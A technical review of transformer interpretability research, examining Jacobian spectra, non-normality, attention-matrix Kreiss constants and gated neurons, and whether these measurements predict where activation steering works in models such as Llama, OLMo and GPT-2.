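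### The low-rank bottleneck

Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the layer Jacobians together to follow a perturbation to the end of the network. Llama's last layer alone has an effective rank of about 436. The effective rank of the product falls as earlier layers are included, reaching 6.7 for the full stack. The full-stack product has an effective rank of 5.9 in Gemma and about 42 in trained OLMo, compared with 326 in untrained OLMo.

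They describe the fall in OLMo as two orders of magnitude, but 326 is only about eight times 42. The true difference may be larger. For Llama, and for OLMo's products of several layers, the calculation kept at most 512 singular values, so none of those effective ranks could exceed 512. Untrained OLMo's last layer, which they analysed in full, has an effective rank of 4,006. The 436 for Llama's last layer is close to the 512 limit, so it is probably too low, while the 6.7 is far below the limit.

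Large eigenvalues are only weakly related to the bottleneck. In Llama, the effective rank falls most steeply in the early layers, where spectral radii are large. But the rank correlation between a layer's spectral radius and the effective rank from that layer onwards is only −0.33 (p = 0.06), and it may arise because both quantities vary with depth.

### Removing the non-normal part

The bottleneck could come from the eigenvalues, if a few are much larger than the rest, or from the non-normal part of each layer. To separate the two, Fernando and Guitchounts wrote each layer's average Jacobian in its Schur form, scaled the non-normal part N by a factor c, and multiplied the altered layers together:

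J(c) = Q(Λ + cN)Q*

The eigenvalues in Λ stay the same for every c. Setting c to 0 makes each layer normal, and setting it to 1 gives back the trained layer.

The matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.8) shows how N can create a bottleneck. Its sixth power has an effective rank of almost exactly 1. Replacing the 5 with 0 leaves the eigenvalues of the sixth power unchanged but raises its effective rank to 1.64, out of a possible 2.

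Fernando and Guitchounts ran two controls. In one, they replaced N with a random matrix of the same total size. In the other, they kept Λ + N but replaced Q with a random basis in each layer. The table gives the effective rank of the whole stack in each case. The figures for the trained networks differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate computation.

| Model | N removed | Trained network | N doubled | N replaced at random | Q replaced at random |
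|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 216 | 16.5 |
| OLMo, trained | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 | 349 | 305 |
| Gemma | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 | – | – |

In Llama, the effective rank varies 18-fold between the first and third columns even though each layer's eigenvalues do not change, so eigenvalues alone cannot predict how narrow the bottleneck is. Varying c made little difference in untrained OLMo, and scaling the non-normal part of R instead of J gave similar results, so the skip connection does not explain the effect.

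Fernando and Guitchounts' further conclusion, that the collapse is not an effect of the eigenvalues, is too strong for Llama and Gemma. With N removed, Llama still has an effective rank of only 45 in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so its eigenvalues and bases already produce a severe bottleneck, which N narrows by a further factor of 6.4. In OLMo, removing N raises the effective rank to 314, close to the untrained network's 326, although the limit of 512 could hide a difference between the two.

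The random bases provide the most informative comparison because they change only how the layers fit together, leaving each layer's eigenvalues and singular values unchanged. In OLMo, the effective rank rises from 55.5 to 305, so knowing every layer's eigenvalues and singular values would not reveal the bottleneck. In Llama, it rises only to 16.5, so the individual layers account for most of the effect.

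Forward alignment, the overlap between one layer's leading outputs and the next layer's leading inputs, is consistent with this difference. For the full Jacobians, it is close to chance in Llama and Gemma and about twice chance in trained OLMo. Without the skip connection, it averages 0.060 in trained OLMo, nearly four times chance, and reaches 0.09 to 0.15 in layers 6 to 14. In Llama it averages 0.019. Training seems to have coordinated neighbouring layers more in OLMo than in Llama, and random bases destroy that coordination.

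The control that replaces N with a random matrix is harder to interpret because it changes N's singular values as well as its directions, and either change could raise the effective rank. A large random matrix amplifies many directions, whereas the trained N may amplify mainly a few. A cleaner control would keep N's singular values and randomise only its directions.

The main experiment also involves an arbitrary choice. The eigenvalues can appear in any order along the diagonal of a Schur form, and different orders generally give different matrices once N is removed. Fernando and Guitchounts do not report results for other orders. The altered matrices also usually contain complex numbers, so they could not be the Jacobians of a real-valued network. The experiment alters a linear model of the transformer, so it does not show how a running transformer would respond.

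### What a low effective rank means for a signal

According to Fernando and Guitchounts, only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the end of the network. The effective rank cannot establish this, because it depends only on the relative sizes of the singular values, whereas a direction decays only if its own singular value is below 1. For example, a cumulative Jacobian that multiplies seven directions by 1,000 and leaves the other 4,089 at their original length has an effective rank of 7.1, even though no signal has decayed.

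The effective rank indicates where most signals end up. In this example, a random vector of length 1 has a component of about 0.04 within the seven amplified directions. That component grows to about 41 while the rest of the vector keeps a length of about 1, so most injected vectors end up pointing mainly along the same seven output directions. But a vector that avoids the seven amplified input directions keeps its full length, and it can still affect the output if the output depends on the vector's final direction. The effective rank therefore does not limit the number of independent features that a network can pass on, although Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that it does.

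### Complex eigenvalues

About 98% of the eigenvalues are complex in every layer of every model. Fernando and Guitchounts take this to mean that trained transformers route information through rotating pairs of directions at every depth.

A random matrix has almost the same percentage of complex eigenvalues. Edelman, Kostlan and Shub (1994) proved in *How many eigenvalues of a random matrix are real?* that an n × n matrix with independent, normally distributed entries has an expected number of real eigenvalues that approaches √(2n/π) for large n. With 4,096 dimensions that is about 51, which leaves a little under 98.8% complex. With Gemma's 2,560 dimensions, about 98.4% are complex. The skip connection doesn't change the count, because it only adds 1 to each eigenvalue.

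The count also doesn't reflect how far each pair rotates a signal. Fernando and Guitchounts include every eigenvalue with an imaginary part larger than 0.000001, so a pair at 1 ± 0.001i counts as much as a pair at ±i, although the first turns a signal in its plane by about 0.06° per layer and the second by 90°. The positions of the eigenvalues are more informative than the percentage. In untrained OLMo, the eigenvalues cluster tightly around 1 after the first layer, and training spreads them into broad clouds.

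### Average Jacobians and isolated tokens

Like the eigenvalues, the self-alignment comes from Jacobians averaged over all 1,000 passages, and averaging can make a layer look more normal than it is. Suppose R has rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) on half the passages, and rows (0, −2) and (0, 0) on the other half. Every Jacobian is then strongly non-normal, but their average is the identity. Some of the near-normality of late layers could come from this averaging. Computing self-alignment separately for each passage would show how much.

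A more serious limitation is that each token passes through an isolated copy of the layer without its context, so its attention weight on itself is 1. In the real passage that weight might be 0.05, with the rest divided among earlier tokens. The isolated calculation would then make the token's own path through attention 20 times too strong. It also leaves out the ways a real perturbation can change where the token attends and spread to later tokens.

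These matrices are therefore exact derivatives of a simplified layer. Fernando and Guitchounts did not steer any of the models, so they did not test whether the matrices predict the gain of a steering vector.

### Which coordinates the layers amplify

Fernando and Guitchounts also asked whether the layers amplify some coordinates of the residual stream more than others. They linked each coordinate to the 20 others with which its activation correlated most strongly and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into communities. They then compared coordinates linked to many communities with coordinates linked to only one.

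In trained OLMo, 24 of 32 layers amplified the well-connected coordinates significantly more, compared with 14 at an earlier stage of training and none before training. In Llama, 16 of 32 layers did the same. In Gemma, four layers amplified these coordinates more and 13 amplified them less. Less normal layers were more likely to amplify them less.

The differences are small. In trained OLMo, the median gap between the two groups is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The number of significant layers also depends on the community algorithm. Three alternatives found a positive effect in 13% to 38% of trained OLMo's layers, instead of 75%.

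### Other ways to linearise a transformer

Fernando and Guitchounts point out that studies using different matrices have also found signals concentrating in fewer dimensions. Three are especially close to theirs. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) freezes a model's nonlinear parts to obtain an exactly linear one. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) compares the singular vectors of different layers. *CAST* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) fits a linear map from each layer's inputs to its outputs.

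| Study | Matrix | Skip connection | Context | Measure of rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernando and Guitchounts | Derivative of each layer, and products of these | Included, then removed | One token alone | Effective rank |
| Golden | Whole model or part of it, with nonlinear parts frozen | Included | Full prompt | Stable rank |
| Aubry and colleagues | Derivative of each layer | Removed | Full prompt | None |
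| Fu and colleagues | Regression over many tokens | Removed | Full text | Number of singular values above a threshold |

### Freezing the nonlinear parts

Golden fixes the divisor in each normalisation step, the gates in the feed-forward networks and the attention weights at the values they take on a particular prompt. What remains is linear, so the final activation y is a sum over the input tokens:

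y = Σ J⁺ᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i and J⁺ᵢ is a matrix that Golden calls the detached Jacobian. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a later version of the study, Golden reproduced the final activation with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the embeddings gives a much larger error.

A linear map that reproduces a layer's output exactly can still mispredict how that output changes under a perturbation. Take the function x·sigmoid(x), which is common in feed-forward networks. At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. Freezing the sigmoid at this value gives a slope of 0.881, which reproduces the output exactly because 0.881 × 2 = 1.762. If x rises to 2.1, the output rises by 0.109. The true derivative at x = 2, which is 1.091, predicts this increase correctly, but the frozen slope predicts only 0.088.

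The error is larger for normalisation. Making an activation 10% longer leaves its normalised version unchanged, so the true derivative in that direction is zero. With the divisor frozen, the normalised version also grows by 10%. Golden notes that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input where it was computed. We can therefore use it to break down an existing output into parts, but we cannot rely on it to predict the effect of an injected vector.

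Golden measured the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It averaged 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B for the first token of 100 short phrases. Fernando and Guitchounts regard the agreement with their own results as strong evidence that the funnelling is real. Both studies find that a few directions dominate the map through the whole network, but their numbers are not directly comparable because the stable rank never exceeds the effective rank and can be much smaller. If one direction has half of the total squared amplification and 100 others share the rest equally, the stable rank is 2 and the effective rank is 20.

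In both studies, input and output directions also differ. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the leading input directions in Llama 3.2 3B correspond to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", while the leading output directions correspond to possible next words, such as "most" and "first".

Golden also tried steering with the detached Jacobian. For a phrase such as "The Golden Gate", Golden computed this matrix up to a middle layer, applied it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt and mixed the result into that layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Golden gives one such example for each of three models. If the matrix has a stable rank close to 1, its output has almost the same direction for any prompt, so the method amounts to adding an ordinary steering vector with variable strength.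 The examples therefore do not test whether singular values predict which vectors work.

### Do different layers share directions?

Aubry and colleagues' results appear to contradict the near-random forward alignment. In more than 30 language models, they found that the leading singular vectors of different layers match, which they call coupling. They measure it by passing one layer's leading input directions through another layer and checking whether those directions come out along the first layer's leading output directions, with the amplification expected of the second layer. Coupling was low in untrained models, grew during training and became strongest between adjacent layers. Models with more coupling scored higher on benchmarks (R² = 0.80).

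Coupling alone cannot predict how much a signal grows, because it only compares different layers' inputs with each other and their outputs with each other. Growth also depends on forward alignment, which compares the outputs of one layer with the inputs of the next. Two layers can have perfect coupling but no forward alignment. For example, if every layer adds half of the stream's second coordinate to its first, no layer reads what the previous ones wrote, and a stack of 32 layers turns (0, 1) into (16, 1). If each layer instead adds half of the first coordinate to itself, coupling is still perfect, but every layer amplifies what the previous ones added, so 32 layers multiply a signal along the first axis by 1.5³², or about 430,000.

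Aubry and colleagues show that coupling would produce exponential growth if each layer's leading input and output directions also matched. The low self-alignment of R in Llama is evidence against this condition.

If adjacent layers shared all their leading directions, the forward alignment between them would equal their self-alignment. In Llama's late layers, the full Jacobians have an average self-alignment of 0.56 but a forward alignment near 0.016, so adjacent layers amplify different directions. The comparison is less clear for R, which Aubry and colleagues studied. Its forward alignment averages 0.019 and its self-alignment is below 0.20, so layers where both are low could still be coupled. Differences in method could also explain the discrepancy with Aubry and colleagues' results, since they used full prompts and did not average the Jacobians.

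Aubry and colleagues also observed that activations grow roughly exponentially with depth in most trained models, and they suggest that coupling explains this. Their argument treats a layer's contribution as R times the activation. But each layer normalises its input, so lengthening the activation usually changes the layer's contribution very little. R times the activation is then close to zero even when the contribution is large. Activation growth is therefore weak evidence about how perturbations grow.

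One small experiment added noise to the last token's embedding in Llama 3 8B. At low noise levels, the noisy and clean activations were more similar at the last layer than at the first. The noise's effect had become smaller relative to the activation, perhaps because attention brought in information from the unaltered tokens.

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that training made the individual layers of two small Pythia models more sensitive to perturbations. The directions that consecutive layers expand also became less aligned, so the whole network stretched perturbations only moderately. This agrees with the low forward alignment in Llama. The measurements cover only a small set of short prompts.

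### Maps fitted to activations

Fu and colleagues recorded each layer's inputs and outputs over 2,000 text sequences and used linear regression to find the matrix that best predicts its outputs from its inputs. They define the matrix's effective rank as the number of singular values above a threshold, by default 0.00001 times the largest. In GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, the effective rank is 740 in layer 1, drops to 323 in layer 3 and rises to 756 in the last layer. They describe this as compression followed by expansion.

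This pattern conflicts with Fernando and Guitchounts's condition numbers, although they write that it resonates with them. Llama's middle layers have the lowest condition numbers, between 100 and 1,000, so their smallest singular value is at least a thousandth of their largest. By the counting rule in *CAST*, these layers would have full rank. The skip connection may explain the difference, since Fernando and Guitchounts include it in their condition numbers and Fu and colleagues exclude it. The rank also depends on the rule's threshold. For GPT-2's layer 3, it rises from 64 to 507 as the threshold falls from 0.1 to 0.00000001 times the largest singular value.

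A regression describes how a layer's outputs vary with its inputs in ordinary text, which can differ from how the layer responds to an injected vector. Suppose a layer copies its input unchanged, but the activations vary in only 300 of 768 dimensions. The layer's Jacobian is the identity, which has rank 768. Fu and colleagues' method sets the response to zero in any direction where the inputs never vary, so the fitted matrix has rank 300. A steering vector in one of the other 468 dimensions would pass through the layer intact, but the fitted matrix would map it to zero.

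## What can attention and neuron weights reveal on their own?

Layer Jacobians describe a model's response to one text at a time. Weights are the same for every text, so researchers have also studied them for signs of how signals propagate. They compare what an attention head or neuron reads from the residual stream with what it writes back. A component that writes the direction it reads should strengthen a signal in that direction, and one that writes the opposite should weaken it.

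### Attention heads that copy or cancel

With its attention pattern held fixed, a head adds this vector to the stream of token i:

Σⱼ A(i, j)·Wz(j)

Here A(i, j) is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j, and z(j) is the normalised stream of token j. W is the value-output matrix, the product of the two weight matrices that transform what the head copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that A and W act separately.

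If a perturbation at token j is an eigenvector of W with eigenvalue λ, the head adds A(i, j)λ times the perturbation to token i, apart from rescaling by the normalisation. The head copies the signal if λ is positive, and cancels part of it if λ is negative and the token attends to itself. The heads that Elhage and colleagues suspected of deleting information have large negative eigenvalues and attend mainly to the current token. How much they delete depends on the text. For example, a head with λ = −0.8 removes 80% of the signal when the token's attention weight on itself is 1, but only 8% when the weight is 0.1.

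The same test applies to words. Multiplying W by the embedding and unembedding matrices gives a matrix that maps each attended token to changes in the output scores. An eigenvector of this matrix is a weighted group of tokens, and a positive eigenvalue means attending to the group raises the scores of the same tokens. The matrix covers only the direct path through one head, without any later layers.

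Eigenvalues describe W's average effect on signals better than its effect on any particular signal. For random unit vectors, the average component of W's output along its input is the sum of W's eigenvalues divided by the number of dimensions. But the matrix with rows (1, −10) and (0, 1), whose eigenvalues are both 1, turns (1, 1) into (−9, 1), which is 129° from the original. A single head also reads few directions, 128 of 4,096 in Llama-3-8B, and the part of a typical random vector that lies in them has only about 18% of the vector's length.

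### Neurons and their gates

In most current models, each neuron in a feed-forward network has three weight vectors, and it writes

φ(g·z)(u·z)d

The product u·z measures how much of the direction u is in the normalised stream, g·z controls a gate, and d is the direction the neuron writes. The function φ is usually SiLU, which is x·sigmoid(x), or the similar GELU.

In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) measured the cosine similarity between u and d for every neuron in 12 models. Later work calls neurons "strengthening" if this similarity is positive and "weakening" if it is negative. In all 12 models, the median similarity was positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the last ones. In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of all neurons wrote clearly along or against a direction they read, and in some layers up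 to half did. Most of these were strengthening neurons. The pattern can differ in older models without gates, such as GPT-2, where weakening neurons are mostly in the earlier layers.

These weights suggest that a signal injected in the early or middle layers of a gated model should grow. But in running models, the feed-forward networks there write against it on average, because most gates have negative inputs. SiLU is negative for these inputs, with a minimum of −0.28, which reverses the neuron's effect. Suppose u and d are the same unit vector, and a perturbation along u leaves the gate unchanged. For each unit of perturbation, the neuron adds 1.76 units along that vector if the gate's input is 2, and subtracts 0.27 units if it is −1.

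| Read and write weights | Gate open | Gate closed |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Strengthens the signal | Slightly weakens it |
| Opposite directions | Weakens the signal | Slightly strengthens it |

Gerstner and Schütze described this reversal in individual neurons. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) measured its combined effect in ten gated models. Between 53% and 91% of the neurons in the layers they studied were strengthening, but at any token 62% to 83% of gates were closed. When they nudged the stream in random directions, the feed-forward network wrote back part of the nudge with the opposite sign, on average 26% of it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 46% in Llama-3.2-1B. With the sign flipped, these figures are the average eigenvalue of the feed-forward network's Jacobian, so eigenvalues describe the typical loss along the injected direction. The nudge can still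 grow in total length, because the network also writes in other directions.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested the explanation by setting the negative outputs of closed gates to zero in one layer at a time. In Llama-3.2-1B, this reduced the share of the previous layer's writing that the feed-forward network removed from about 50% to about −3%, a slight amplification. With the layer's input held fixed, that result follows almost directly from the arithmetic. In a stronger test, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B further while gradually removing the negative outputs, so that other neurons could take over the damping. The damping still fell to zero, compared with 32% in a normally trained control. The model's predictions became worse, but controls that lost as much accuracy in other ways kept the opposition between layers.

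This damping depends little on what a signal means. Patrawala and colleagues reported in 2025 that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's contributions, and suggested that each layer filters out unsuitable contributions from the one before. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that the feed-forward network damped the parts of a contribution that helped prediction at nearly the same rate as the parts that harmed it. In the six models with the clearest cancellation, 55% to 70% of it would remain if the next layer damped its predecessor's contribution only as much as it damps a random vector. In three models with weak cancellation, the figure was 40% to 50%, which met the criterion Dam and Gopalakrishnan had set in advance for rejecting the claim that most cancellation is unspecific.

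An injected vector is therefore likely to meet opposition whatever concept it represents. Patrawala and colleagues proposed that this is why steering often needs a large strength, but Dam and Gopalakrishnan's steering test did not settle the question.

Models without gates also damp signals, and their weights do have the expected sign. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) trained three such models with 405 million parameters each. The share of neurons that write against the direction they read rose from about half to 83% with training. Among the 16 most strongly coupled neurons in each layer, the share was 98.5%. The opposition was strongest in the middle of the network.

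They also randomly re-paired the read and write vectors without changing the vectors themselves. None of the shuffled versions came close to the structure of the trained layers. Shuffling does not change the singular values of the separate read and write matrices, so those values cannot show whether a layer damps or amplifies a signal.

### The attention pattern as a matrix

Value-output matrices and neurons change the vector held at a token, while the attention pattern determines which tokens receive it. For a text of n tokens, the pattern is an n × n matrix A, which depends on the text as well as the weights. Li studied attention patterns in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B on 128-token texts.

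The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so every entry of the attention matrix A above the diagonal is zero. A triangular matrix is normal only if it is diagonal, so A is non-normal for any head that moves information between tokens. The eigenvalues of A are its diagonal entries, the shares of attention that tokens give to themselves, so they do not depend on how a token divides the rest of its attention.

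The first token can attend only to itself, so A always has an eigenvalue of 1. The right eigenvector has the same value at every token, because averaging identical values leaves them unchanged. The left eigenvector is nonzero only at the first token. Together they form a matrix P that copies the first token's value to all n tokens. Length is measured over the whole text, so one unit copied to 128 tokens has a length of √128, or about 11.3.

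This fixes the raw Kreiss constant, which measures the potential for temporary growth. Near z = 1 the resolvent is approximately P/(z − 1), so the constant is at least ‖P‖ = √n. Li obtained 11.314 for every matrix, trained or random, so the raw constant reflects only the number of tokens.

To isolate what the model learned, Li subtracts P. Let D = A − P. Since AP, PA and P² all equal P, the products DP and PD are zero, and the cross terms vanish when we multiply A by itself:

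Aᵏ = P + Dᵏ

The same approach works for a product of different layers, because the layers all share P. D describes how differences from the first token's value change. The table shows this for two invented heads.

| Attention of every token after the first | Eigenvalues of D | Most amplification after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to the first token, 10% to itself | 0.1 and a single 0 | 1.13 | 0.11 | About 10⁻⁶³ |
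| All to the previous token | 0 | 11.27 | 11.22 | 8.00 |

Ranking the heads by their eigenvalues puts them in the wrong order. The second head is a chain like those in recurrent networks, with a long memory even though all its eigenvalues are zero.

### Heads that damp and heads that amplify

Li calculated the Kreiss constant of D for every head. As a baseline, Li shuffled the attention weights in each row among the tokens that the mask allows. This keeps the attention equally concentrated but removes the learned choice of tokens.

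| Model | Heads | Significantly below the baseline | Significantly above it | Median Kreiss constant relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 125 | 12 | 0.34 |
| Pythia-410m | 384 | 330 | 38 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,024 | 1,021 | 2 | 0.22 |

Most heads in the large group below the baseline are attention sinks, which put much of their attention on the first token. The strongest sinks in GPT-2 put 79% to 97% of their attention there and have a Kreiss constant of 1, the minimum. They damp differences between tokens, as the first invented head does.

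The minority of heads that amplify are mostly those that route information from the previous token. In all three models, heads that attended more to the previous token tended to have higher Kreiss constants relative to the baseline (correlations of 0.54 to 0.60). But GPT-2's best-known previous-token head has a constant of 9.6, and its shuffled version has 9.1, so concentrated attention alone explains most of that value. Repeatedly applying the matrices of two other GPT-2 heads amplified differences almost 16-fold, with peaks after 19 and 64 applications. GPT-2 applies each head only once, so this growth does not occur in the model itself.

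A head can also switch roles depending on the input. Induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, behave as sinks on ordinary text. When Li gave GPT-2 repeated sequences, these heads' Kreiss constants roughly doubled, from 1.0–1.6 to 2.0–2.8. We therefore cannot determine from the weights alone whether such a head will damp a given signal.

How relevant D is to steering depends on where we add the vector. If we add it at one token after the first, P contributes nothing, so D and A have the same effect. In the invented previous-token head, such a signal moves forward one token per step and keeps its length. The 11-fold amplification occurs only for signals that include the first token. If we add the same vector at every token, the perturbation is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue 1, so every attention pattern passes it on unchanged, while D maps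 it to zero.

### Multiplying attention over depth

Li followed differences through a whole network by averaging the heads in each layer, subtracting P from each average and multiplying the results across layers. The eigenvalue estimate is the product of the layers' spectral radii. The table shows medians over texts.

| Model | Layers | Largest surviving difference | Eigenvalue estimate | Actual value divided by estimate | Same ratio after shuffling |
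|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.9 × 10⁷ | 4.8 |
| Pythia-410m | 24 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7.4 × 10⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 9.7 × 10⁻²² | 7.5 × 10⁻³³ | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ |

The estimates are too small because few heads in a trained model attend strongly to the current token, which makes the average diagonal entries and their product small. Signals that move between tokens persist much longer than these entries imply.

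According to Li's abstract, this error is absent in the shuffled versions, but that is roughly true only for GPT-2. For shuffled Llama matrices, the eigenvalue estimate is about 17 million times too large. Eigenvalues are a poor guide for both trained and shuffled Llama matrices, but training changes the direction of the error.

The size of the error also overstates its practical importance, because a signal of 10⁻²¹ has no more influence on a model than one of 10⁻³³. In a version for GPT-2 that gives the skip connection and attention equal weight, 41% of the largest difference survives all 12 layers. The eigenvalue estimate is still too small by a factor of about 300, and here the signal is large enough that it could affect the model. Even this version leaves out the value-output matrices, which can cancel what the attention pattern preserves, and the feed-forward networks, which damp signals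 as described above.

### Switching off the sinks

A few coordinates of the residual stream take values thousands of times larger than the rest, and earlier work linked them to attention sinks. Li held the three largest at zero or at their typical value throughout each network. In Llama-3-8B, attention to the first token fell from 67.5% to 4.9%, and the median Kreiss constant of D rose from 1.41 to 7.44, about the level of the shuffled baseline. Holding three random coordinates fixed had almost no effect. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the sinks remained under the same intervention, so those models must produce them in another way.

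The experiment is good evidence that the large coordinates cause the sinks in Llama. The link from sinks to damping is mostly mathematical, since the Kreiss constant is calculated from the same attention matrix. The intervention was also drastic, more than doubling prediction loss in all three models. Li used only eight texts. The experiment does not show how a steering vector would travel through a Llama model that works normally without sinks.

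### Can a matrix identify the heads that matter?

Li also compared how well the two kinds of measurement predict six properties of held-out heads, using a regression model and rules fixed in advance. The first set of features included eigenvalues, matrix norms and simple properties of the attention pattern. The second included the Kreiss constant, pseudospectra and further measures of non-normality. The table shows where the second set predicted better than the first or improved predictions when added to it.

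| Property to predict | GPT-2 small | Pythia-410m | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of a difference survives to half the network's depth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How large a difference becomes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Whether it grows before it decays | No | Yes | No |
| Which heads attend to the previous token | Yes | No | Yes |
| Which heads are induction heads | No | No | No |
| Which heads matter causally | No | No | No |

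In direct comparisons, the advantage of the non-normal features in the first row is consistent but modest. In Llama, they explained 45% to 46% of the variance and the eigenvalue set explained 31% to 42%, depending on how Li scaled the features. The predicted property is itself calculated from attention matrices, so the result shows that one description of a matrix helps to predict another, but it is not evidence about what the model outputs.

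Only the last row concerns a head's effect on the model's performance. There, both sets of features explained almost none of the variance in the damage caused by removing a head, and were no better than chance at finding the five most important heads. For induction heads, by contrast, the first set explained about 60% of the variance, so the non-normal features had little to add.

A single matrix may be insufficient because two heads can have identical matrices even though a later head depends on the output of only one of them. In that case, only removing the head it depends on does damage. Li concludes that a head's importance is a property of the network's wiring. This agrees with the gain formula, in which amplification is only one of three factors.

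### Query-key matrices

The failure extends to the weights that determine which tokens a head attends to. A head scores each pair of tokens as z(i)ᵀMz(j), where M is the query-key matrix. If M is symmetric, swapping the two tokens leaves the score unchanged, whereas an antisymmetric part makes the score depend on their order.

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) compares the eigenvalues of M in seven models. Four encode position outside M, and the other three use rotary position encoding, which rotates parts of the query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. In the rotary models, the five heads that attended most to the previous token had eigenvalues with unusually large imaginary parts, typically in about the top fifth of all heads. In the other four models, such heads were typically near or below the 25th percentile. With only seven models, a split this clean would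 occur by chance with probability 0.029.

The rotary heads are unusual only compared with other trained heads. Their imaginary share is about 0.61, close to that of a random matrix, while training lowers the median head's share in the Pythia models to between 0.40 and 0.45. As with whole-layer Jacobians, complex eigenvalues need to be compared with a random baseline before they can be treated as evidence of learned rotation.

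Interventions show that this signature does not indicate how important a head is. In GPT-2, Li removed the antisymmetric part of M from one head at a time and measured the loss on repeated sequences. For one induction head, the loss rose from 0.21 to 1.77, an increase 15 times the next-largest. None of the spectral measures predicted which heads would be sensitive, with correlations of about 0.1 or less. In the rotary models, the largest effect came from removing the order-dependent rotary part of a head that ranked first or second for attention to the previous token. Attention patterns were therefore a better guide to the critical head than any measure computed from its matrix.

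Li also trained small two-layer models, each penalized for a spectral property. All learned the task fully but took 1.4 to 2.9 times as long. A particular spectrum can therefore make a solution easier to find without being necessary for it.

### Freezing attention during steering

Steering can act through attention by changing which tokens attend to which, or by changing the information passed between them under the existing attention pattern. To separate these effects, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, steered how readily three models refuse requests. At each new token, they ran the model without steering and stored its attention patterns, then ran the steered model on the same text with the stored patterns in place of its own.

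Freezing the attention patterns reduced the effect of steering by only 8.8% on average, while freezing the value vectors, the content that attention moves, reduced it by 64%. Removing the steering vector's direct effect on the feed-forward networks reduced it by 45%. Most of the effect therefore passed through existing attention routes and the feed-forward networks, but Li's depth products model only the attention routes.

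To help explain what the steering vector did, Cheng and colleagues also multiplied it by each head's value-output matrix and looked for the words closest to the result. For some heads, these words were related to refusal, even when the words closest to the steering vector itself made no sense. At least one important head wrote the opposite of a refusal-related direction and worked against the steering. This calculation uses only the weights and the vector, although Cheng and colleagues chose the heads by measuring their effects in the running model.

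The result may depend on the steering method, which added the same vector at every token. A weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, so the steering vector's direct contribution through attention does not depend on the attention pattern, apart from rescaling by the normalisation. When a vector is added at a single token, the pattern determines how much of it each later token receives. The frozen runs also used text that the steered model had already generated, so the stored patterns could reflect earlier effects of the steering.

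## Can spectral measurements predict where steering will work?

Experimenters want to know, before running tests, which layer to steer and whether steering can work for a given concept. In 2026, one study used Jacobians to predict the effect of steering at every layer almost perfectly, while another found that steering worked worst where the network amplified random perturbations most.

### A linear model with 32 dimensions

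Nettasinghe and Joseph predicted the gain at each layer of GPT-2 on ten classification tasks, including sentiment, irony and toxicity. The steering vector v(l) at layer l is the difference between the two classes' mean activations, scaled to length 1. They defined the output as the final activation's component along the last layer's difference of means, so the gain at layer k is how much of the concept reaches the end per unit added at layer k.

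The full Jacobian of one layer of GPT-2-large is a 1,280 × 1,280 matrix. Nettasinghe and Joseph replace it with a 32 × 32 matrix in three steps.

First, they choose 32 perpendicular directions at each layer, including the steering vector v(l), and make them the columns of a matrix E(l). To find the other 31, they apply the Jacobians to steering vectors, average the results over 128 prompts, carry them forward through later layers, and remove any overlap. The columns therefore cover the directions that injected signals tend to take.

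Second, they compute the derivative of each layer along these directions only, which gives the small matrix

A(l) = E(l+1)ᵀ J(l) E(l)

Third, they multiply the small matrices from the injection point to the last layer. Because the output direction is one of the last layer's 32 directions, the predicted gain is a single coordinate of the result.

They made these predictions on one set of prompts and measured the real gains on another, using injections of length 0.1. The table shows how well the predicted and measured gains agreed across layers, averaged over tasks and three random seeds.

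| Model | Dimensions | Rank correlation | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 1,024 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2-large | 1,280 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

The best layer depended on the task. The gain rose almost steadily towards the last layer for some tasks and had a broad peak in the middle and late layers for others. The predictions followed both shapes in GPT-2-large, so they did more than reproduce a general trend with depth.

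The accuracy is partly expected, because both the prediction and the test concern small perturbations. GPT-2's causal mask prevents a change to the last token from affecting the others, so the full Jacobians give each prompt's gain exactly when the injection is small enough. The gradient of the output also gives these gains, for every layer, in a single backward pass. The main finding is that 32 dimensions are enough to predict the gain accurately.

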